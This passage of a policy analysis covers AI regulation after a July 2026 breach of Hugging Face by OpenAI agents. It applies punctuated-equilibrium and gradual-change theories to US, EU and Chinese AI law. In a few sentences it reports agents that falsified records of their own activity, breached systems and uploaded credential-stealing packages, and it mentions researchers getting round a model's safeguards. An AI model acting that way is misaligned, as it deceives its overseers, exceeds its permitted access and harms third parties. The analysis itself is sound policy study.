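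The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice that OpenAI signed does the same, but neither document is legally binding. The act covers models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July when the incident was already under way, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural basis for a duty to report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting the incident. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine model makers until August anyway.

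Two other incidents suggest that the July report depended partly on goodwill. In May, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

American law required less. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them apply only after physical harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of the agents in July did falsify records of their own activity, so this clause might have applied, but the developer decides whether it does. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature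 passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the breach, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

Much of this criticism comes from one organisation, LawAI, whose director of US policy was also among the experts Booth quoted. But California's government seems to accept it. An executive order now directs state officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the one in July. LawAI wants the definition to be based on events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not harm results. LawAI would also let officials add new kinds of incident without a new law.

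### How the two models did

The July breach was sudden, and most of its harm was potential, which Birkland's wider definition of a focusing event allows. The breach fits less well with the requirement that officials and the public learn of the danger at the same time. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, so insiders knew of the danger before outsiders did, unlike in a tanker accident.

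The cause was unusually clear for an AI incident. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause within five days of Hugging Face's announcement and published a technical report within six weeks. But Congress had no bill close to passing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a comprehensive House draft in June, but party leaders showed little interest, according to NPR. The Senate negotiators had not yet introduced their own bill.

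When a disaster occurs and no bill is ready, the disaster model predicts inquiries and voluntary standards but no statute within eighteen months. Hawley did announce a Senate inquiry into the breach in September, and the accord followed. Kingdon's framework predicts nearly the same outcome when no text is under negotiation: executive action and voluntary commitments. Neither model has failed so far, but this was an easy test. Congress had never passed a comprehensive AI law, so someone who knew neither model and bet on no law would have been right too. Anyone writing down these predictions in December also already knows what happened in the autumn.

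The models do differ on what should trigger action, and Kingdon's framework did better on this point. The Senate responded more visibly to a resignation and a series of warnings, which harmed no one, than it had to the breach. The accord also looks more like a general remedy than a response to the events of July, since safety teams, auditors and board committees would suit almost any AI problem. California's order fits the disaster model better because it deals with the kind of incident that had just happened.

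It is also the best evidence of policy learning in the sequence, since it implies that officials had found a fault in a particular tool, although so far they have only asked for recommendations. Congress shows less sign of learning. Two months after the breach, Speaker Johnson said the companies should regulate themselves.

### Whether the window produced only promises

As of 6 December, five months of alarm had produced, at the federal level, a set of promises that the companies can break without penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, but the December announcement left it voluntary.

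The administration can impose binding measures quickly. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and had to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month. The White House's choice of a voluntary accord in September therefore probably reflects its preferences more than a lack of power.

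### Whether the next Congress will act

Five months is too short a time to conclude that the window for legislation has closed. Of the three American laws in the disaster cases, only the drug amendments of 1962 passed within five months.

The election also helped supporters of regulation. Democrats won the House, and on 18 November they elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their House leadership. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure in addition to the kill switch. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act grew out of their June draft.

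The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace weaker state ones but would reject a bill that stops states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that moved towards this position by keeping the more protective state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. Republican leaders and the White House want federal rules to override state ones, so changes made to win over House Democrats may lose other votes the bill needs.

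A bill would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the administration to keep its light-touch approach and sees room only for a modest law. Londono would welcome that result, but the president's veto power limits what Congress can pass regardless of that preference.

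The congressional calendar is another reason for doubt. The 1938, 1962 and 1990 laws each passed in the same Congress that was sitting when the disaster happened. The current Congress will end 171 days after Hugging Face's announcement, and sponsors who reintroduce their bills in January will also have to revive attention to the issue. If the disaster model is right, Congress will not have passed a major statute on advanced AI by mid-January 2028, eighteen months after the breach, unless something new happens first.

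### Whether the breach mattered much

The timing suggests that warnings from inside the industry did more than the breach to move Congress. The kill switch bill came within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, but the Senate talks became public almost two months after it, and people close to the talks cited a resignation. NPR also attributed the new urgency to warnings from industry leaders.

This is suggestive, but it has two problems. Congress is normally away for most of August, so a quiet month is weak evidence of how seriously its members took the breach. The July breach may also have made the warnings more credible, even if it was not what senators mentioned. A researcher who says that companies could lose control of their models is easier to believe when one company has just done so, and LaCasse links the September proposals to the recent cyberattacks as well as to the resignation.

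The evidence on electoral politics is stronger. Congress left the same week the pressure peaked. NPR observed that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control one or both chambers in January. Republicans had not agreed on an approach among themselves. With or without the breach, a bill that needed both parties was unlikely to pass in the seven weeks before an election.

If Congress passes a law in 2027, people will probably credit the July breach. The law's contents would be better evidence of the breach's influence than its date. A duty to report losses of control during internal testing, including those involving unreleased models, would suggest that the Hugging Face breach shaped the law. If the law required outside audits and settled the dispute over state powers but did not cover internal testing, it would owe more to Congress's existing drafts and to what the companies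 had asked for.

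## Long stability followed by sudden change

Congress spent the autumn of 2026 discussing AI bills and passed none. This is how legislatures treat most subjects most of the time, according to punctuated equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Under the theory, governments leave a policy nearly alone for years or decades and then change it a great deal at once. Because obstacles stop small changes, the changes that get through are large.

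American pensions went through such a cycle. After Congress amended the Social Security system in 1939, two presidents asked it to expand the system, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) reports that Congress made only two very minor adjustments in the next decade, even though an expansion would have raised revenue that the government badly needed during the war. Then in 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Spending, which had grown 3 percent the year before, rose by 25 percent and then by 37 percent. The problem and the proposals had existed throughout, so Kingdon's framework would have to attribute the delay to politics. Baumgartner and Jones also try to explain how the delay affects the eventual law.

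### Attention and friction

Their explanation has two parts. First, policymakers can follow only a few subjects at a time, so they watch a handful of familiar indicators and miss or ignore the rest until something forces them to look. Second, making a decision takes effort even when they are paying attention. It is easier to get a hearing on a bill than a vote, and easier to get it through one chamber than to make it law. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen distinguish the effort needed to notice that a decision is needed, find out the facts, reach agreement and carry the agreement out. They think that in American lawmaking, reaching agreement takes much more effort than carrying it out.

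In quiet periods, negative feedback keeps policy stable. When someone proposes a change, the people who benefit from the existing policy push back, and the proposal fails. Occasionally, a first success for the critics attracts allies, who win further successes and attract more allies. This positive feedback produces sudden change.

### How American nuclear policy changed hands

The best-known case in the 1993 book is nuclear power. In the 1950s a small group ran American nuclear policy: the Atomic Energy Commission, the joint congressional committee that oversaw it, the reactor makers, the electricity companies and the scientists who worked with them. All of them wanted more reactors. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It needs an institution that limits who takes part in decisions, and a public image good enough that outsiders see no reason to interfere. In *The Politics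 of Disequilibrium*, their proposal for the book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, Americans were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous.

The change began in the late 1960s, when scientists started to disagree in public about radiation limits and whether emergency cooling systems would work. Their criticism gave outsiders a reason to get involved, and the outsiders took the dispute to places that the circle did not control, which Baumgartner and Jones call venues. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to consider a plant's environmental effects before licensing it. Other congressional committees started to hold their own hearings. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. Each new venue produced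 more unfavourable news about reactors, which brought in more critics.

Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The blog post *Subsystem collapse* quotes Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 definition of this kind of outcome as a reorganisation that lets in interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry". The policy monopoly was gone before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which people often blame for ending the growth of American nuclear power. Electricity companies had also stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

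Economic pressures could instead explain the cancellations. Reactors became much more expensive to build in the 1970s while demand for electricity weakened, so companies had reasons to cancel them regardless of public opinion. But part of the cost came from delays and new safety requirements that critics had won, so the two explanations are hard to separate. France faced the same news about reactors, but by 2000 it got more than three quarters of its electricity from them and had cancelled only two plants. French opponents had fewer courts and committees to turn to, which fits the theory. But France also had a state-owned electricity company and little fuel of its own, so this comparison alone can't settle the question.

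The policy changed because other people were now making the decisions. Nobody in the original circle had to learn anything, and the commission's engineers could still believe what they had in 1955.

### A model of the jump

The two men and their colleagues later replaced this story with a more general model. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares policymaking to an earthquake. Two plates of the earth's crust push against each other, and friction holds them in place until enough pressure builds up to make them slip. In government, the rules that block action are the friction, and political mobilisation is the pressure. Officials do little about a problem until it passes some threshold of urgency, then rush to make up for their neglect.

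Jones, Sulkin and Larsen write the idea as an equation. In a government without costs, the change in policy, R, is proportional to the signal from the outside world, S, so R = βS. If acting has a cost, C, then R = βS − C, and the government does nothing until βS exceeds C. For the same signal, this equation gives a smaller response than the costless one. The large jump comes instead from the demands that pile up while the government does nothing.

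In an invented example, three countries face new demand for regulation every year, and the amount in any given year is the same for all three. Each government acts when its unmet demand exceeds a threshold, and then meets all of that demand. The thresholds are 0, 8 and 15, and are higher where acting is harder.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
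| New demand | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy change, cost 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy change, cost 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Policy change, cost 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The government with a cost of 8 acts in year 5, when its unmet demand reaches 9. The government with a cost of 15 waits until year 9 and then makes a change of 16. All three governments make about the same total change over the decade, but those with higher costs wait longer and make larger changes when they act.

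Only one unit of new demand arrives in year 9, less than in most other years. A historian who looked for the cause of the major reform in that year's events would find something minor, and might conclude that politicians had overreacted. A worse shock in year 3 would have produced no reform. This may be one reason why studies of disasters find so little connection between an event's severity and the policy that follows.

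### Measuring punctuation

Researchers can't observe unmet demand, so they study the sizes of the changes. Budgets are convenient because every change is a number. In Denmark, the median change in a programme's budget from 1985 to 1986 was 1.4 percent (Breunig 2006). In the same year, the government cut the energy and environment budget by more than 20 percent and increased the foreign affairs and justice ministry's budget by 13 percent.

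If governments adjusted their policies in proportion to thousands of unrelated problems, the changes should roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. Punctuated policy has too many tiny changes, too few moderate ones and too many huge ones. Kurtosis measures this. For n changes x with mean m, it is

k = [Σ(x − m)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − m)² / n]²

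The fourth power gives a great deal of weight to values far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

For the government with no cost, the mean change is 1.8. The top of the fraction is 0.579 and the bottom is 0.56², or 0.314, so the kurtosis, k, is 1.8. For the government with a cost of 15, the mean change is 1.6. Nine values are 1.6 below the mean and one is 14.4 above it, so the top is 4,306, the bottom is 23.04², or 531, and k is 8.1. For the government whose cost is in between, k is 3.25.

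Ten values are far too few for a real test, and researchers normally want several hundred. Even then, one extreme value can dominate the kurtosis, so many studies also report L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to outliers and is about 0.123 for a normal distribution. *Why we should use the Gini coefficient to assess punctuated equilibrium theory* criticises the field's reliance on kurtosis and L-kurtosis and proposes the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, instead. In the invented series, the Gini coefficient is 0.22 for the costless government and 0.90 for the one with a cost of 15.

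### What the tests found

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen tested the theory on fifteen sets of American data with more than 300,000 observations in all. They expected kurtosis to be lowest where decisions are cheap, as in elections and share prices, higher in Congress, and highest in budgets. These are most of their results:

| Yearly, daily or election-to-election change in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| House elections | 3.67 |
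| Presidential elections | 5.85 |
| Share prices (Dow Jones) | 7.63 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 |
| Statutes | 23.81 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 |
| House hearings | 29.28 |
| Federal spending since 1800 | 59.55 |
| Spending authorised by Congress, by programme | 85.29 |

Every kurtosis value is above 3. The average is 6.4 for elections, markets and news coverage, about 23 for the policy process and 72 for budgets, which is the order the theory predicts. The order within the groups fits the theory less well. Statutes have lower kurtosis than hearings, even though passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. In a second test, which fitted a curve to the tails of each distribution, statutes were the most punctuated part of the policy process outside the budget, as expected.

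Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues extended the test to 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. Comparing stages within one country should isolate the effect of the institutions, because the newspapers, the parliament and the treasury all face the same events. The researchers concluded that punctuation increases from stage to stage in all three countries. They regard L-kurtosis as the most accurate single measure. The averages of their published L-kurtosis values are as follows, counting Danish radio news as 0.25 because the printed .025 looks like a misprint.

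| | Elections, media and protest | Policy process | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Budgets are far more punctuated than anything else. But lawmaking is only slightly more punctuated than elections in Denmark and Belgium, and no more so in the United States. American statutes score 0.25, the same as executive orders and slightly less than House elections.

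This matters for AI because AI rules are mostly laws, not budgets. The statute data also count the laws Congress passes on each of 19 broad topics, so they show when lawmakers shift between topics but not how much any law changed. The claim that friction makes laws larger therefore depends on an analogy with spending and on case studies such as Social Security and nuclear power.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern in national budgets under presidential and parliamentary systems. Increases were more punctuated than cuts in most systems, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. The differences between countries also matched their formal institutions. L-kurtosis ran from about 0.3 in the United Kingdom, where a majority government can do much as it likes, to about 0.6 in Belgium, where many parties and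 regions have to agree. This is the most direct evidence that more veto points, the places where someone can block a decision, mean bigger jumps, though it comes from seven countries, all democracies.

### A fat tail has many possible causes

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues called their finding a general law because budget changes seemed to follow a power law, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size: f(x) = x^(−α). A power law forms a straight line when plotted with logarithms on both axes, and the budget data looked fairly straight. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke (2019) objected that several other distributions with fat tails, meaning many extreme values, also look straight on such a plot.

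Fatke reanalysed 204 yearly changes in American federal spending. Fatke first found the size above which a power law fits best, which left only 60 changes to study, then generated artificial data from that power law and counted how often they fitted it worse than the real data did. The test rules out the power law if this happens in 10 percent of trials or fewer. The figure was 25 percent for total spending, 62 percent for domestic spending and 42 percent for defence, so the test did not rule it out. But three other curves fitted about equally well, and Fatke could not distinguish between them with these data.

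According to *Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023), measurement errors bias the stricter tests, and modern methods have not found good support for a power law even in earthquake sizes, the usual textbook example. So Fatke's result weakens the claim that public budgets follow a law of nature, but not the finding that they change in jumps, since all the curves that fit have fat tails.

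The cause of the jumps is harder to identify. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen acknowledge that bandwagons and fads can produce the same pattern as friction, because politicians who copy each other all move at once. News coverage also changes in jumps, although editors can switch subjects with almost no friction. Demand for regulation may also rise suddenly. If little happens in AI for years and then ChatGPT comes out, even a government with no friction would change policy suddenly.

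Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the order of events, so shuffling a budget's yearly changes at random would leave it the same. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) examined the order of changes in 60 categories of American spending from 1947 to 2014. Almost 65 percent of the changes were part of runs of four years or more in one direction. Medicare, the health programme for older people, grew from 19 billion dollars in 1967 to almost half a trillion in 2014 without any one dramatic year. The runs had kurtosis as high as the rest of the data, and about a fifth of the upward runs produced 80 percent of the growth, so jumps and trends often occur together.

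Officials may also learn while policy is stable. Segal and Baumgartner cite Daniel Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration, which describes how the agency slowly developed its scientific case for stricter regulation between the laws of 1938 and 1962. When this happens, the date of a sudden policy change is weak evidence of when officials learned.

The theory's most serious limitation for forecasting is that it does not predict when the jump will come. In the invented series, the date was easy to work out because the demand and the cost were given. Nobody can measure either for a real government, and Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues explain that the threshold also moves. It rises when a war or a recession takes up attention and falls when a related subject is already under discussion. They conclude that no fixed level of a problem will reliably produce a response. This means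 that someone can explain any period of inaction, however long, as pressure building up.

### China, the European Union and the United States

The theory predicts that a system with few veto points will act earlier and in smaller steps than a system with many.

China's internet regulator and its partner ministries can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. An EU law needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An American statute needs the approval of both chambers, which in practice usually means 60 of the 100 senators, and of the president. China regulated generative AI well before the EU, and had already issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. The EU has passed one large AI act, and Congress has passed no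 general AI law.

The order so far matches the prediction, but with only three cases, that could easily be a coincidence. The friction model also doesn't explain why the EU acted before the United States, since both have many veto points. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues are unsure whether the American system should have more friction than a parliamentary one. It has more places to block a law, but also more places to start one, and a federal country can settle some questions state by state, which lowers the stakes of national decisions. AI laws in California and New York may relieve some of the pressure for a federal law. If so, the federal law will come later or be smaller than a count of veto points suggests.

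One crude way to measure the size of regulatory change is to count the separate binding duties that national law places on AI developers. If Congress has passed a major AI statute by the end of 2035, it should account for more than half of all such federal duties, while no single measure should account for more than half of China's. If American duties instead accumulate fairly evenly through clauses in defence and spending bills, the friction model will have failed. Kingdon's framework led to the prediction that most new federal provisions would be narrow clauses of this kind. Both predictions could come true, because many narrow clauses and one huge act would together form a series with high kurtosis.

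The finding that governments expand policies more abruptly than they cut them also suggests that the EU is more likely to trim and postpone parts of the AI Act than to repeal it all at once. A single law before 2030 that repealed most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models would be evidence against this prediction.

### Are authoritarian governments smoother?

Research on authoritarian budgets casts doubt on China's speed as evidence for the friction model. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) compared spending under military rule (1964–1985) with spending under elected presidents (1995–2010). They expected the generals, who faced few checks, to make more abrupt changes, and L-kurtosis was indeed higher under the generals (0.409) than under democracy (0.382). They also report that Wai Fung Lam and Kwan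 Nok Chan found more friction in Hong Kong's undemocratic system than in democracies.

Their explanation is that autocrats can act with less agreement from others but have more difficulty finding out what is wrong. Elected politicians hear about problems from voters, journalists and opponents, and may lose their jobs if they ignore those problems. An autocrat who censors the press hears less, and can safely ignore a problem until it threatens the regime. By then the problem is large, and nothing prevents a drastic response.

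The difference between the two regimes in Brazil is small. When Rey and colleagues calculated L-kurtosis separately for each year, the averages were almost identical and not statistically distinguishable. They also left out 1986 to 1994 because hyperinflation and accounting changes made the figures unreliable. Neither study covers mainland China. The evidence gives reason to doubt that autocracies are smoother than democracies, but it doesn't show that they are more punctuated.

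Even if they are, the finding does not contradict China's record on AI. Kurtosis describes changes across the whole budget, not the lag on any one subject. A government that can attend to only a few things may act very quickly on those and neglect the rest. China's leaders made AI a national priority in 2017, and they closely watch what people can read and say, which chatbots affect. Noticing AI and deciding what to do about it therefore took them little effort.

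If this reconciliation is right, China should regulate quickly where an AI system threatens political control or a stated national goal. Where the harm falls on people who struggle to be heard, such as workers managed by software, it should act slowly, then abruptly once the harm causes unrest. Something like this happened to its internet companies, which grew for years under light supervision until regulators stopped the share sale of the payments firm Ant Group in November 2020 and then imposed a series of fines and new rules. If China regulates harms to people who struggle to be heard as early and as gradually as it regulated chatbots, poor information is not the obstacle that Rey and colleagues describe.

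### What the missing American statute shows

In the friction model, the United States lacks a general federal AI statute because demand for one has not overcome the obstacles to passing it, though that demand may still be strong. Congress expanded Social Security in 1950 after ten years of failed bills, which an observer in 1949 could have taken as evidence that the next year's bill would fail too.

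Congress's inaction also doesn't mean that a large law is coming. Demand for a law can fade as well as build, because the problem eases, states or courts deal with it, or the public loses interest. People remember 1950 because the reform happened, but nobody has counted the subjects on which Congress did nothing for twenty years.

We can also infer little about learning from the missing statute. Members of Congress may have changed their minds about AI but been unable to pass a bill, or they may not have changed their minds at all. An executive order is more direct evidence of what a president wants, because it needs only one signature, but the next president can revoke it just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's.

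A bill can fail because procedural friction blocks a majority that supports it or because no such majority exists. In the first case, bills should win committee votes or pass one chamber with support from both parties, then fail in the other chamber, at the 60-vote threshold or by presidential veto. In the second, they should fail earlier. The AI safety bills of 2026 mostly failed early. This does not rule out a hidden majority, because leaders who control the timetable can also stop bills before a vote, but no recorded vote has yet shown one.

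## Gradual change through amended and reused law

While Congress was failing to pass an AI law, American and European agencies were applying older laws to AI. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models without needing a new statute. Scholars of gradual change think governments adapt mostly by reinterpreting existing laws or amending a few articles at a time, and only occasionally by passing large new laws.

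### Muddling through

In the classic account, *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the official would list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, rank them, work out how each possible policy would affect each one, and choose the best policy. Lindblom thought this was possible only for very simple problems. In practice, officials compare the existing policy with a few slightly different alternatives, choose one, and expect to do the same again before long.

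Lindblom thought this was sensible as well as common. Officials know roughly how the last small step turned out, so they can predict the results of the next one better than those of a leap. If they are wrong, the mistake is small and they can correct it soon. People who disagree about a policy's purpose can also often agree on the next step. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct is much the same.

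### Layering, conversion and drift

The small steps Lindblom described mostly leave a policy recognisable. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that such steps can also add up to a transformation. Mahoney and Thelen's 2010 chapter, *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, gives the example of the British House of Lords, which grew out of informal talks between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century and outlived the society that produced it.

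Mahoney and Thelen distinguish layering, conversion and drift from displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. They expect the type of change to depend on the strength of veto players (people or bodies who can block a change) and on how much discretion a rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it. *Gradual institutional change* (2013), a blog post on their theory, quotes them as expecting change in the "soft spots" between a rule and its enforcement.

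If veto players are strong and the rule is precise, reformers can neither remove the rule nor reinterpret it, so they add something alongside it. If veto players are weak and the rule is loose, reformers can put it to a new use. Jacob Hacker, who studied American social policy, proposed a different scheme in 2004, in which he expected drift where a law is too precise to reinterpret and the legislature is too divided to amend it.

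| Veto players | Discretion in the old rule | Mahoney and Thelen expect | Hacker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Layering | Drift |
| Strong | Much | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak | Little | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak | Much | Conversion | Revision or replacement |

### Conversion: Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' personal information. Ten days later the president of Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The board confirmed the order on 8 April. The Garante based the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had applied since 2018 and doesn't mention chatbots.

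According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training models on it. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and asked for a meeting.

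The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April before the service could return. They included a public explanation of how training used personal data, a way for people to object, and an age check. The GDPR, an older law, gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, which was awkward to apply to ChatGPT. Correcting a database is simple, but a language model has no single record to correct, so one of the Garante's conditions asked OpenAI to erase the data wherever correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April.

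The Garante later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, so the case should have moved to Ireland before the Garante reached its decision that November.

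Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as the only final GDPR decision by a European authority on the launch of generative AI. Regulators achieved more by threatening action. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the 2023 order. Meta delayed training models on Europeans' public posts by almost a year after talks with the Irish regulator. The same regulator took X to court in 2024 and got it to stop using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

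Conversion was therefore quick and changed products, but it set almost no precedents. It can also address only the issues the old law covers. The GDPR let the Garante ask where OpenAI got its training data, but not whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

### Layering in China, drift in the United States

China has issued a series of fairly narrow rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a feed, took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on synthetic media followed on 10 January 2023 and the interim measures on generative AI on 15 August 2023. All three cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their basis.

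Each set of rules reuses parts of the earlier ones. The 2022 provisions required companies to register with the government any algorithms that could sway public opinion. The rules on synthetic media and generative AI require companies to use the same register, and the generative AI measures also reuse the labelling requirement from the synthetic media rules.

American health privacy law is an example of drift. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, federal privacy rules bind health insurers, the firms that process their claims, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. Congress extended the duties to their contractors in 2009. The rules protect what a patient tells a doctor about a symptom, but usually not what the same patient types into a general-purpose chatbot at home, because the chatbot's owner doesn't belong to any of these groups. Nobody has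 weakened the act, but it covers a shrinking share of what people disclose about their health.

The Federal Trade Commission has filled part of this gap by conversion. In February 2023 it first enforced a 2009 rule on health data breaches, against the prescription discount firm GoodRx, and in 2024 it revised the rule to clarify that it covers health apps. But the rule mainly requires companies to tell people about a breach or an unauthorised disclosure, which is much less than a doctor owes a patient.

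These cases fit Hacker's scheme better than Mahoney and Thelen's. China's regulators face few vetoes and write specific rules, so Mahoney and Thelen would expect them to replace old rules instead of adding to them. Congress has many veto players and the health privacy list is precise, so they would expect layering there. The Italian case fits either scheme, depending on whose veto counts. The EU's legislators could hardly have amended the GDPR in ten days, but nobody could stop the Garante from using it. But three cases chosen to illustrate three types can't show which scheme is better, and scholars usually apply these labels after the event, when it is easy to make one fit.

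### Which law delayed AI models in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in June 2026, provides the clearest measure of how much old law matters. It examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7 percent reached the UK late or not at all. The study found 68 such cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model.

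This is weak evidence that the AI Act does not hinder releases. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

The comparison with the UK is more informative because the UK kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, the text of an old law matters less than how regulators interpret and enforce it, as the theory of conversion suggests.

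Outsiders rarely know why a company has held back a product. GovAI had to rely on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying launches to undermine the rules. Meta had the highest share of releases that were late or missing in the EU, at about 26 percent. Caution about its users' data could explain that as well as a political motive could.

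The delays have also become rarer. No publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that regulators had clarified the rules and companies had become better at complying. Some of this may be policy learning, since regulators had to work out how a 2016 law applied to a technology its drafters had not considered.

### How the EU amended the AI Act

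The Commission proposed amending the AI Act within sixteen months of its entry into force. The proposal, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", would simplify the act and postpone its duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted the new start dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

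| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amendment |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions |
| 28 April | Talks fail after 12 hours |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council gives final approval |
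| 27 July | The amendment enters into force |

The negotiators already agreed on the delay, but the April talks failed because they were divided over AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and industrial machines (Casovan, 2026, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). Parliament wanted to leave these products to those laws, while the Council and the Commission wanted to keep them under the AI Act. The compromise moved only machinery out of the Act. For other products, the Commission can remove particular AI Act duties where the product's own law protects people equally well.

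Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* (2026) describes the publication on 24 July as coming "at the very last minute". Had it come ten days later, the high-risk duties would already have applied. These are the main dates now in force:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models; new generative AI systems must mark their output |
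| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

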